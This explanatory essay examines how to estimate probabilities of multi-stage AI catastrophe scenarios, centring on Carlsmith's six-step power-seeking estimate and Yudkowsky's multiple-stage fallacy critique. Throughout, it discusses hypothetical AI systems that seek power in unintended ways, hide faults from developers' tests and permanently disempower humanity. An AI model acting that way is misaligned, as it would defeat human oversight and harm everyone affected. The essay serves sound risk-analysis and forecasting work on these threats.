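# How to judge the weakest steps in multi-stage AI catastrophe scenarios

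## How a chain of steps becomes a probability

A multi-stage AI catastrophe scenario describes how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster through several events, each of which depends on the ones before it. In a typical scenario, people build very capable AI systems, the systems pursue faulty goals, and humans lose control. Safety engineers describe accidents in much the same way. For example, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a risk scenario as a logically ordered chain of events leading from a single hazard to a concrete harm.

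Philosophers and forecasters have estimated the probability of such scenarios for some years, and regulators now want estimates too. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods. The code does not define these methods, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, and experts have not agreed on what they are.

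A forecaster can estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly, or split the scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and combine the estimates. The rules for combining them come from elementary probability theory and are not specific to AI.

### One scenario, three treatments

Here is an invented scenario in four steps, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Probability, if all earlier steps have happened | Probability that events get this far | Probability that events stop just before this step |
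|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company builds an AI system that can run large organisations without human help | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2. The system has goals its developers did not intend, and their tests miss this | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 3. The system tries to take control of the government | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 4. The attempt succeeds and nobody can reverse it | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Multiplying the four numbers in the second column gives 0.04, or 4%. This is a conjunctive estimate, a probability found by multiplying the probabilities of steps that must all happen.

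The same table can be drawn as an event tree, a diagram that starts from a first event and branches at each later point where things may go well or badly. This tree has five endings, the four harmless ones in the table's last column and the catastrophe, and their probabilities add up to 1.

Now suppose there is also a 0.03 probability that a small group inside the company uses the system to seize the government. This is a second path, meaning another set of steps that is enough to bring about the outcome. If "catastrophe" means that the public permanently loses control of its government, either path leads to it, and the total probability is the sum of the two paths' probabilities minus the probability that both occur. A fault tree shows this structure by working back from the catastrophe to its causes. An OR gate at the top joins the two paths, and an AND gate below it joins the four steps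 of the first.

### The chain rule

The rule behind the multiplication is, for three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A fourth event, D, adds a fourth factor, the probability of D given A, B and C, and each further step adds its own probability given all the steps before it. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the formula in this form.

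Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, which is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. This equals the step's ordinary probability only if the step is independent of the earlier ones, meaning that whether they happen has no bearing on it. The *Handbook* gives two everyday examples of events that are not independent. An overheating resistor can change the chance that a nearby transistor fails, and Monday's weather affects the chance of rain on Tuesday.

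It also uses a card example to show how much the difference can matter. If you draw two cards from a full pack without putting the first one back, the chance of getting at least one ace is 0.149, and the chance of getting at least one king is the same. Multiplying the two gives a 0.022 chance of getting both, almost double the correct figure of 0.012. The multiplication ignores the dependence between the two events, since an ace takes up one of the only two places a king could fill.

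In the AI scenario, the same mistake makes the result too low, and by much more. An AI system cannot succeed in taking control unless someone has built it and it has tried, so the ordinary probability of step 4, judged from today, is only 0.04. The ordinary probabilities of the four steps, shown in the table's third column, are 0.80, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04. Their product is about 0.0016, roughly a twenty-fourth of the correct 0.04. It is too low because each later probability already includes the doubt about the earlier steps, and multiplying counts that doubt again.

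Multiplying the overall probabilities of two steps can understate the risk when the steps share a cause. Suppose that half of AI companies are careful and half are careless. At a careful company, testing and post-release monitoring each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. At a careless company, each has a 50% chance. For a company of unknown type, each safeguard therefore fails with probability 0.30, and simple multiplication gives 0.09 for both failing. The true figure is 0.13 (half of 0.01 plus half of 0.25), because a company whose testing has failed is probably careless, which raises the chance that its monitoring also fails from 0.30 to about 0.43.

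Engineers call such a shared factor a common cause. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) list fire, flooding, vibration and a shared manufacturing history among the examples. They note that if one such cause can disable every component whose failure the disaster requires, the risk of disaster can come down to the risk of that one cause. Someone judging step 4 of an AI scenario therefore has to assume that steps 1 to 3 have happened and work out what else would probably be true. For example, a company whose tests missed a dangerous fault may well have poor defences elsewhere.

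An analyst can multiply the probabilities of the steps in any order, provided each one is conditional on the steps already included. For two steps, P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(B) × P(A given B). Scenario writers usually use chronological order because it makes the conditions easier to imagine.

### Several paths to one outcome

For two paths, the rule is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction removes the double-counting of cases where both events happen. With one die, the chance of throwing a two is 1/6 and the chance of an even number is 1/2. The chance of one or the other is still 1/2, because two is an even number.

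In the AI scenario the overlap is smaller. Suppose that both paths happen in 1% of all cases, with the small group seizing the government and the system later taking it from them. The total is then 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.06.

With more than two paths, an analyst must subtract every pairwise overlap, add back every three-way overlap, and so on. If the paths are independent, the analyst can instead multiply their chances of failing to get the chance that all of them fail, then subtract that from 1 to get the chance that at least one succeeds. Ten independent paths at 3% each give 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Adding the probabilities gives 30%, and when addition is wrong, it is always too high. But if the ten "paths" are ten descriptions of the same course of events, the total is 3%.

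Real paths to an AI catastrophe are rarely independent, because they have steps in common. Both paths in the example depend on the company building the system. If it does, the chance that at least one path completes is 0.075. Multiplying this by 0.8, the chance that the company builds the system, gives 0.06 again.

Published work on AI risk tends to rely on one rule or the other. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives two examples. Joseph Carlsmith treats catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions to all hold. Nate Soares makes a disjunctive argument that any one of several conditions could bring about catastrophe. The entry describes both models as simplifications, since a disaster may follow from two conditions together or from a third alone.

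### Two bounds

However the events depend on one another, a chain can be no more probable than its least probable step, and an outcome is at least as probable as the most probable path to it.

Both limits hold for the same reason. Whenever all the steps in a chain happen, each individual step happens too, so the chain cannot be more probable than any of its steps. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) gives the example that a thing cannot be more likely to be square than to have four sides. Likewise, whenever one path is completed, the outcome occurs, so the outcome is at least as probable as any single path. The first limit also holds for conditional probabilities, because multiplying by numbers no greater than 1 cannot increase a product.

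These limits reduce how much someone has to argue. If they can defend a figure of 1% for one step, the whole path is at most 1% likely, and they don't need to discuss its other steps. To show that the catastrophe is at least 10% likely, they only need to defend a figure of 10% for one path.

Edgington uses a matchbox to show how much the probability of two events both happening can vary. Two broken matches, one 0.9 long and the other 0.8, lie lengthwise in a box of length 1. They must overlap by at least 0.7 and cannot overlap by more than 0.8. Likewise, if two events have unconditional probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of both is between 0.7 and 0.8. If the events are independent, it is 0.72.

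For less probable events, the range of possible joint probabilities is proportionally far wider. Ferson and colleagues draw two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22 as circles of those areas. If one circle is entirely inside the other, the chance of both events is 0.22. If the circles do not touch, it is zero. If the events are independent, it is about 0.06. The chance of at least one event ranges from 0.29 for nested circles to 0.51 for separate ones. Ferson and colleagues credit the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with discovering these limits in 1935.

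The range of possible answers also widens as the chain gets longer. Suppose each of ten steps has an ordinary probability of 0.9. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 90%. If each fails in a different tenth of the possible cases, some step always fails and the chance is zero. A list of ordinary probabilities therefore puts only loose limits on the chance that a long chain is completed. The conditional probabilities determine it exactly, which is why so much of the argument about step-by-step estimates is about whether people have really supplied them.

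### Four meanings of "weakest step"

Critics of a scenario often go for its weakest step, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

In the simplest sense, the weakest step is the one with the lowest probability given the steps before it. In the invented scenario, that is step 4, at 0.25.

Others use "weakest step" to mean the step with the least evidence behind it. This may not be the least probable step, because a low probability can rest on excellent evidence, as it does for a lottery ticket, and a middling one may only reflect ignorance. For example, the 0.80 for step 1 might come from a long record of progress in AI, and the 0.50 for step 3 from someone who had no idea and chose the midpoint. Step 3 would then be the weakest, even though two of the four steps have lower probabilities.

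A third group uses "weakest step" to mean the step that people disagree about most. If one forecaster gives step 2 a probability of 0.05, another gives it 0.90, and they agree on everything else, then step 2 accounts for the whole difference between their final estimates. But disagreement is a poor guide to how much evidence exists, because people can agree on a probability that none of them has good grounds for, or disagree despite plenty of data.

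The last meaning is the step whose failure would remove most of the risk. In the four-step chain taken alone, this doesn't single out any step, because preventing any one of them brings the 4% down to zero. The steps differ once the second path is included. Both paths need step 1, so preventing it removes the entire 6%. Preventing step 4 removes only half, because the small group's path stays open at 3%. Step 1, the most probable step in the chain, therefore matters most for prevention. Reliability engineers quantify this with importance measures.

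A premise in a logical argument, like a step in a scenario, can be very doubtful and still make no difference to the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) sets out a result by the logician Ernest Adams: a conclusion's uncertainty can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties, each weighted by how much the argument needs that premise. In the worked example, the most doubtful of four premises gets a weight of zero because the conclusion follows from the other three. Two of those three can replace each other, so each gets a weight of one half. Adding the uncertainties without weights gives an upper limit of 9/11 for the conclusion's uncertainty, and weighting them lowers that limit to 3/11.

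### What the dispute is about

People who disagree about the method still agree on the arithmetic. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky advises against estimating a probability by listing many steps and multiplying, and he coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for reaching a misleadingly small number this way. But he insists on using conditional probabilities, as the chain rule requires, and he objects to the probabilities people assign and the alternatives they forget.

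Small changes to each step's probability can change the overall probability a lot. If one person gives each of four steps a probability of 0.5 and another gives each 0.7, they get overall probabilities of about 6% and 24%. The rule for alternative paths is just as sensitive. Twenty independent paths give about 33% if each has a probability of 2%, and 64% if each has 5%. The online essay *AI doom is not only disjunctive* warns that arguing over whether a scenario is a chain of steps or a set of alternative paths may distract from the probabilities of the individual steps.

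Omitting a path causes an error that is harder to notice, because an unlisted path adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. Even if 4% is the correct probability for one path, the catastrophe as a whole could have any higher probability. The rules of probability cannot show whether a model is complete, meaning that it includes all the paths that matter. Jackson and colleagues report that experts disagree about both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values of the key parameters.

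## The case for multiplying step by step

The best-known step-by-step estimate of AI risk is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He split the scenario into six steps and gave each a probability conditional on the steps before it, as the chain rule requires.

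### The six steps

The steps concern "capable agents", the table's term for AI systems with three properties. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand what they could do with more power over people and the world.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, if all earlier steps have happened | Probability that events get this far |
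|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build capable agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed agents seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
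| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spent little time on step 1. He relied mainly on his colleagues' forecasts and invited readers to substitute their own probability. One colleague, Ajeya Cotra, extrapolated from the human brain and trends in machine learning, and estimated a more than 65% chance that world-transforming AI would arrive by 2070.

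His 80% for step 2 reflects how useful such agents would be. Running a company or a research programme takes planning and a broad grasp of what is going on, so people will want machines that have both. He isn't more confident because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the same work. He is also wary of claims that a task "obviously" needs some human ability, which he thinks have a poor record.

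Carlsmith gives step 3 only 40%, although he expects it to be very difficult to build an agent that would never seek power under any circumstances. Developers only need an agent that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and they can limit its abilities, monitor it, and train it against any power-seeking they can see. Step 3 also requires the dangerous alternative to look good enough to release, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many faults unless the system hides them.

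Carlsmith puts step 4 at 65% mainly because, if steps 2 and 3 have happened, less careful developers will probably start using risky agents and their competitors will feel pressure to follow. But he also expects smaller accidents to give some warning first, and companies have a strong incentive to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far short of humans losing control. Carlsmith therefore thinks people might well contain the problem at step 5. He still gives that step a 40% probability because, if things have gone this far, the world is already in serious trouble. He gave step 6 little thought, and put it at 95% rather than 100% to allow for the chance that the systems in charge would create a good future anyway.

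The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total and doesn't show which steps he had changed his mind about. He never treated the original figure as precise. When he tried high-end numbers for every step, the product reached about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

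### Checking the answer with other versions

Carlsmith saw three ways this procedure could mislead. People may not fully imagine how their beliefs would change if the earlier steps had happened. They may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so every added step pulls the total down. And the catastrophe may happen even if one of the steps does not.

To test for the second problem, and perhaps the first, he wrote an appendix that cuts the argument to three steps:

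- Capable agents become possible and affordable (65%).
- Safe agents are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy (35%).
- Dangerous agents, once deployed, disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%).

These multiply to 4.6%, which he again rounds to 5%. The middle figure is 35% instead of 40% because this version does not assume strong incentives, and without them fewer people would find a dangerous agent attractive. The shorter version drops a condition and therefore covers more scenarios, so its total should be at least as high as the longer version's. It is half a percentage point lower, but that hardly matters when all the inputs are multiples of five.

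The match between the two totals is weak evidence that the number of steps did not bias him. He already knew his first answer, and he admits he had grown used to thinking in six steps. Giving the two versions to different people would be a better test.

The appendix also restates both versions so that each step is a reason for things to go well. In the three-step form, there is a 35% chance that capable agents won't be possible in time. If they are possible, there is a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build. If safe ones are much harder to build, there is an 80% chance that humans still avoid catastrophe. The total chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe is 0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80), or about 95%. The six-step form also gives about 95%.

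These positive versions address a different bias. Some people think it is a virtue to be sceptical and give a low probability to any claim they are given. When the claims are worded as good news, that habit raises the estimate of catastrophe instead of lowering it. But rewording keeps all six steps, so it doesn't test whether six is too many.

### What a critic has to do

Anyone who thinks 5% is wrong has to say which of the six numbers they would change. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Rohin Shah filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided he had set step 4 too low and moved to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference to being more optimistic about possible remedies. Superforecasters, people selected for strong records in forecasting tournaments, later gave numbers for the same steps.

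The method is more useful when the totals are far apart. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave the three steps of the short version 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. This is 17 times Carlsmith's total. His estimate is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the first step, 2.7 times for the second and almost 5 times for the third. So they disagree most about what happens after someone deploys a dangerous agent, and least about when such agents will be possible.

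That gave them something specific to discuss. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic to this, and said he had been thinking about revising step 5 to connect damage on that scale more closely with total loss of control.

The comparison works only if both people mean the same thing by a step. Carlsmith concedes that his wording is too loose to guarantee this. Soares used his own idea of a dangerous AI system instead of Carlsmith's definition, and suspected that this had moved some of their disagreement from the third step to the second. But verbal labels would have been even vaguer. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked the report's reviewers for rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible" and "significant risk".

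### Hidden steps and separate evidence

Carlsmith points out in his report that estimating the probability of the whole outcome directly, or using very few steps, can hide the fact that several conditions must all hold. Someone who asks only whether AI will take over may picture a system running out of control and assume that humans would then lose power. Carlsmith makes this a separate step, the fifth in his chain, and leaving it out would raise his total from about 5% to about 13%. He adds that a possible bias in one method does not show that another method is better.

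Each step also has its own evidence. Surveys and trends in computing bear on step 1. For steps 3 and 4, Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded the players only for hiding or finding, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because doing so helped them win. This is a small example of a system acquiring resources without being directly rewarded for it, though Carlsmith notes that the world was very simple and that it is unclear how much the players were planning.

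History is more relevant to step 5. Soares points to Covid-19, which he calls a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicts that governments still won't ban risky research on viruses. Carlsmith finds this fairly compelling, but replies that much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a strong reaction against nuclear power. Both arguments are about how societies respond to warnings, which people can study without settling how AI works.

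Other researchers have examined parts of the chain separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table matching Carlsmith's steps with a similar but more detailed set of claims. One claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This is much easier to investigate than the whole scenario.

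Splitting a scenario into steps does not guarantee that its most disputed assumption gets its own step. In *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the mathematical theorems that some researchers use to support instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals will all have reason to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Carlsmith also sees this idea as one of the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead. In his six-step argument, it is part of the reasoning behind steps 3 and 4 rather than a separate step, so a critic who rejects it has to work out how far to lower the probabilities of those steps.

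### How many steps an argument really has

Soares objects that breaking an event into many steps tends to make its estimated probability too low. Carlsmith replies that this depends on the event. He gives the example of predicting that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. This requires several unlikely things to happen, and the right way to judge it is to estimate each part more or less independently. Carlsmith thinks that a very specific forecast of how some technology will develop over the next five years can also require several unlikely things, though less obviously.

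In his view, every argument has a true degree of "conjunctiveness", meaning how far it depends on separate things all happening, and a good formulation matches that degree. A rule against long lists of steps would therefore be as mistaken as a rule in favour of them. He calls the skill of choosing the steps a "discriminating taste". This weakens his defence, because two people with different tastes can divide the same scenario differently, and he has no general test to decide between them.

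Carlsmith defends his choice with a short, three-step version of the argument: advanced AI arrives, making it safe is a real problem, and people fail to solve that problem. He thinks the argument needs all three steps, and that a reasonable person can be unsure about each for largely separate reasons. He says that with so few steps, nobody can fairly accuse him of adding more just to lower the final probability.

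He advises treating each common cause as a step of its own. If Donald Trump's skill as a campaigner determines whether he wins a nomination, a forecaster should estimate how likely he is to have that skill, and also allow for him winning without it. Even the steps in the shark prediction could turn out to have a common cause. If you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction knows something, and consider the lightning strike more likely than you did before.

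For AI, Carlsmith suggests very fast progress, general incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is broadly right about AI. As an invented example of what such a step would add, suppose that, once steps 1 to 3 have happened, the world's institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If they are incompetent, step 4 has a probability of 0.9, and step 5 has a probability of 0.5 if step 4 happens. If they are competent, the figures are 0.4 and 0.175. The chance of both steps happening is (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.175) = 0.26, the same as Carlsmith's 0.65 × 0.40, but the added step shows that 87% of the risk comes from the case where institutions are incompetent.

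Carlsmith's six steps do not include institutional competence or the speed of progress, and he told Soares that he hoped to do more work on such factors. He also doubted that every pair of steps has much in common. How hard it is to make AI safe, for example, seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds.

### A lower bound

Carlsmith says in the report that his method gives a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power before 2070 without all six steps happening. Someone might build a dangerous agent out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. A system might also seek power without having all three of the properties in his definition. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, making the total 6% or 7%. The figure also leaves out AI catastrophes that do not centre on misaligned systems seeking power,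 such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

Carlsmith thinks few paths avoid his steps. Almost any story in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity includes capable agents, enormous damage and the loss of human control, so steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 exclude very little. The exceptions are mainly cases where the incentives are weak, or where making AI safe is easy and people still fail to do it. He told Soares that he did not think these came close to accounting for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right about that and about his six probabilities, including the missing paths would less than double his 5% estimate.

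## The case that multiplication gives answers that are too low

Yudkowsky described the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016, in a post about an election forecast. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people who multiply the probabilities of many steps defend their low answer by saying it avoids the conjunction fallacy. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of those events alone.

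A small answer can be correct, as it is in Carlsmith's example of the lottery winner and the shark. Some readers have taken the name "multiple stage fallacy" to mean that the chain rule is wrong, a mistake nicknamed the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The chain rule is a theorem, so if the answer is too low, the numbers or the choice of steps must be wrong. Yudkowsky lists three possible errors. People may fail to make each probability conditional on the earlier steps, ignore other paths to the outcome, or avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

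### Silver's forecast

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. His article, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", listed six stages Trump had to survive: the crowded early campaign, closer scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the collection of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which multiplies to 1 in 64, or 1.6%, for all six.

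By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the six steps. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, gave him a 74% chance of the nomination. At 50% for each of the two remaining steps, his chance would have been 25%. Yudkowsky suggests that the market price reflected about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. He thinks Silver had probably pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already beaten most of his rivals.

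The market price alone doesn't show that 2% was a bad forecast. If the first four steps stay at 50% each and the last two together rise to 74%, the total is only 4.6%. The March price also reflected information nobody had in August, such as the early voting results. And Silver had moved away from his scheme before anyone voted. Morris (2016), reporting on Silver's later review of his mistake, puts Silver's early January forecast at 12 or 13%. At least four steps still lay ahead, and four steps at 50% each would have given 6%.

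One surprising nomination is also poor evidence of a systematic bias. Events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty, and this forecast became famous because it failed. Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, earlier candidates who had lost. A fair test would also count the low forecasts that came out right.

Silver's own explanations are mostly about the evidence he used. He said he had not built a real statistical model, and Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees. Silver also thought he should have started from a probability of 10–12%, which would still have made Trump a long shot. Silver (2026), in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, called the forecast "the biggest mistake of my career". He had learned from the 2012 primaries that insurgent candidates surge in the polls and then fade under scrutiny.

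This is closer to Yudkowsky's diagnosis than it may seem. If Silver believed that the party always stops such candidates, that belief lowered all six of his probabilities. Each step Trump passed was evidence against that belief and a reason to raise the remaining probabilities.

### Conditioning on a surprise

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In world A, each of six steps has a probability of 0.9, perhaps because the party has lost its power to stop an outsider. In world B, each step has a probability of 0.1. Within each world, the steps are independent.

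Suppose a scenario has six steps, and we are equally likely to be in world A, where each step has a probability of 0.9, or world B, where each has a probability of 0.1. Each step's average probability is 0.5, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. But if the steps are independent within each world, all six happen 53.1% of the time in world A and one time in a million in world B. The true probability is the average of these, 26.6%, which is 17 times as high.

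The chain rule gives the same answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps:

| Step | Chance that this is world A, if all earlier steps have happened | Conditional probability of the step | Probability that events get this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.328 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.295 |
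| 6 | over 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.266 |

Most of the increase in the chance of world A comes from the first step, which raises it from 50% to 90%. A forecaster who sees that the steps are connected, but raises the probability of each later step only to 0.7, gets 0.5 × 0.7⁵, or 8.4%, which is still less than a third of the right answer.

The error is this large only because the two worlds are so different. If each step had a probability of 0.6 in one world and 0.4 in the other, the true figure would be 2.5%, and multiplying the averages would give an answer about one percentage point too low. Anyone who claims an estimate has this error therefore needs to say what the common cause is and how strongly it affects each step.

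Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. His second example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed some 30 things that could go wrong.

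In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that his numbers were conditional, as a footnote to the original post explained. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business covered only cases where society had not already collapsed. He also thought it unlikely that running a simulation of him would cost too much, because a civilisation able to try would probably have very cheap computers. But he agreed that it is hard to put yourself in the position of someone who has seen several surprising things happen, which he considers a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

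A note below the reposted version of Yudkowsky's essay illustrates the difficulty using Kaufman's figures, which imply about a 3% chance that he is successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, one explanation might be that cryonics had become a big, successful business. Someone would then be more likely to develop the technology for revival, and most of the remaining ways to fail would become less likely. A forecaster would have to search for explanations like this at each of the 30 or so steps.

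Kaufman also objected that two examples were not enough to call the method a fallacy. He pointed to conversion funnels, which businesses use to estimate, for example, how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. In his experience, estimating each step works much better than guessing the overall rate. Multiplication succeeds here, but a business can measure the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the people who reach one step go on to the next. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to estimate theirs without such data.

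A more recent dispute concerns AI directly. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%, using five ways that things could go well:

- Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe (70%).
- Better methods make them safe (70%).
- A near miss leads people to shut the AI down (60%).
- The AI is unable to defeat humanity (20%).

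Each figure assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. In 2026 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. Bentham's Bulldog had already defended himself on conditioning, saying that he had explicitly assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that his steps were unlike Silver's, where passing the first three would make the rest very likely. Harms answered that telling yourself you are conditioning doesn't mean you have done it properly.

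That is true of any step-by-step estimate, so it doesn't show that this one is too low. A more specific criticism is that Bentham's Bulldog gives better methods a 70% chance of working, the same as ordinary training, even though ordinary training has by then failed. That failure suggests that the problem is hard, which should make better methods less likely to work too. Lowering their chance to 50% would raise his total from 2.6% to 4.3%.

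### Paths outside the list

Yudkowsky says missing paths didn't play a critical role in Silver's forecast, and Kaufman thinks they hardly affect his own. The main alternative Kaufman considered was reviving the frozen body instead of scanning the brain. He put the probability of that below 0.1% because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic.

AI catastrophe could plausibly happen in several ways, and multiplying the steps of one scenario leaves out the others. Harms says that the five-step estimate omits people using an obedient AI to do something terrible, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and humans gradually losing influence as AI outcompetes them. But Bentham's Bulldog had estimated deliberate misuse separately, at 8%, so part of this disagreement is about which outcome the 2.6% is meant to cover.

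There is a good argument that underestimating the correlation between steps lowers estimates more than leaving out paths does, although missing paths often get most of the blame. With six steps that can each happen or not, the product covers only one of 64 combinations, but most of the other 63 can't plausibly end in an AI takeover. Carlsmith thinks the paths he left out would less than double his estimate. In the two-worlds example, by contrast, ignoring the common cause makes the answer 17 times too low.

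The argument also explains why people miss these correlations. Their estimates for different steps tend to come from a few general beliefs. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps, for example, will probably expect both that safety methods will stop working without warning and that an AI could take over quickly. Someone who thinks commercial pressure usually beats caution will expect companies both to build dangerous agents and to release them. If a step happens that such a belief had made seem unlikely, the forecaster should doubt the belief and revise every other estimate that depends on it, but most people revise only the estimate for that step.

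People also tend to estimate a scenario's probability because someone else finds it likely. If the early steps come true, that is evidence that the other person understands something, even if the forecaster can't tell what it is. The forecaster should then trust that person's predictions about the later steps more, but this is hard to do while reasoning from one's own picture of the world.

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his steps, and these provide a little evidence of such correlations. Reviewers who gave one step a high probability tended to do the same for others. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of steps, 13 are positive. If the correlations were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only about 0.4% of the time.

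This is very weak evidence. The correlations aren't independent, since each step appears in five of them. The calculation also leaves out one reviewer. Soares had given numbers for only three steps, so the calculation spreads two of his figures evenly over five of Carlsmith's steps, which gives him high numbers on all five. More importantly, the calculation compares different people, so it suggests that pessimists tend to be pessimistic throughout but doesn't show that any reviewer's conditional probabilities were too low.

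A connection between steps does not always raise the later probabilities, as the earlier example of drawing an ace and a king shows. An AI accident that does a trillion dollars of damage could raise or lower them. It would be a sign that AI is dangerous and that society is handling it badly, but it would also frighten governments into acting.

### Numbers near the middle

The remaining error is that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. Multiplying enough of these always gives a small result, so this error would lower the estimate even if the forecaster understood the conditions perfectly.

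Soares quantifies this argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps, their overall probability will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's answer of about 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4%. Soares worries that the 5% mostly reflects this habit rather than facts about AI.

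Carlsmith's individual probabilities don't fit Soares's hedging explanation very well. They range from 40% to 95%, with a geometric mean of 61%. If Carlsmith had simply been hedging, his three-step version should have given a total about eight times as high as his six-step version, but the two totals nearly matched. This is only weak evidence in Carlsmith's favour.

The effect appears faintly in Soares's own numbers. His three steps gave 77%. When he quickly estimated all six, he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Some of the drop came from the end of the chain. He had first given a single 95% to everything that follows the release of a dangerous system, but in the longer version he gave 95% to the trillion-dollar damage and another 95% to the loss of human control. He took the lower total as a sign that he, too, had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

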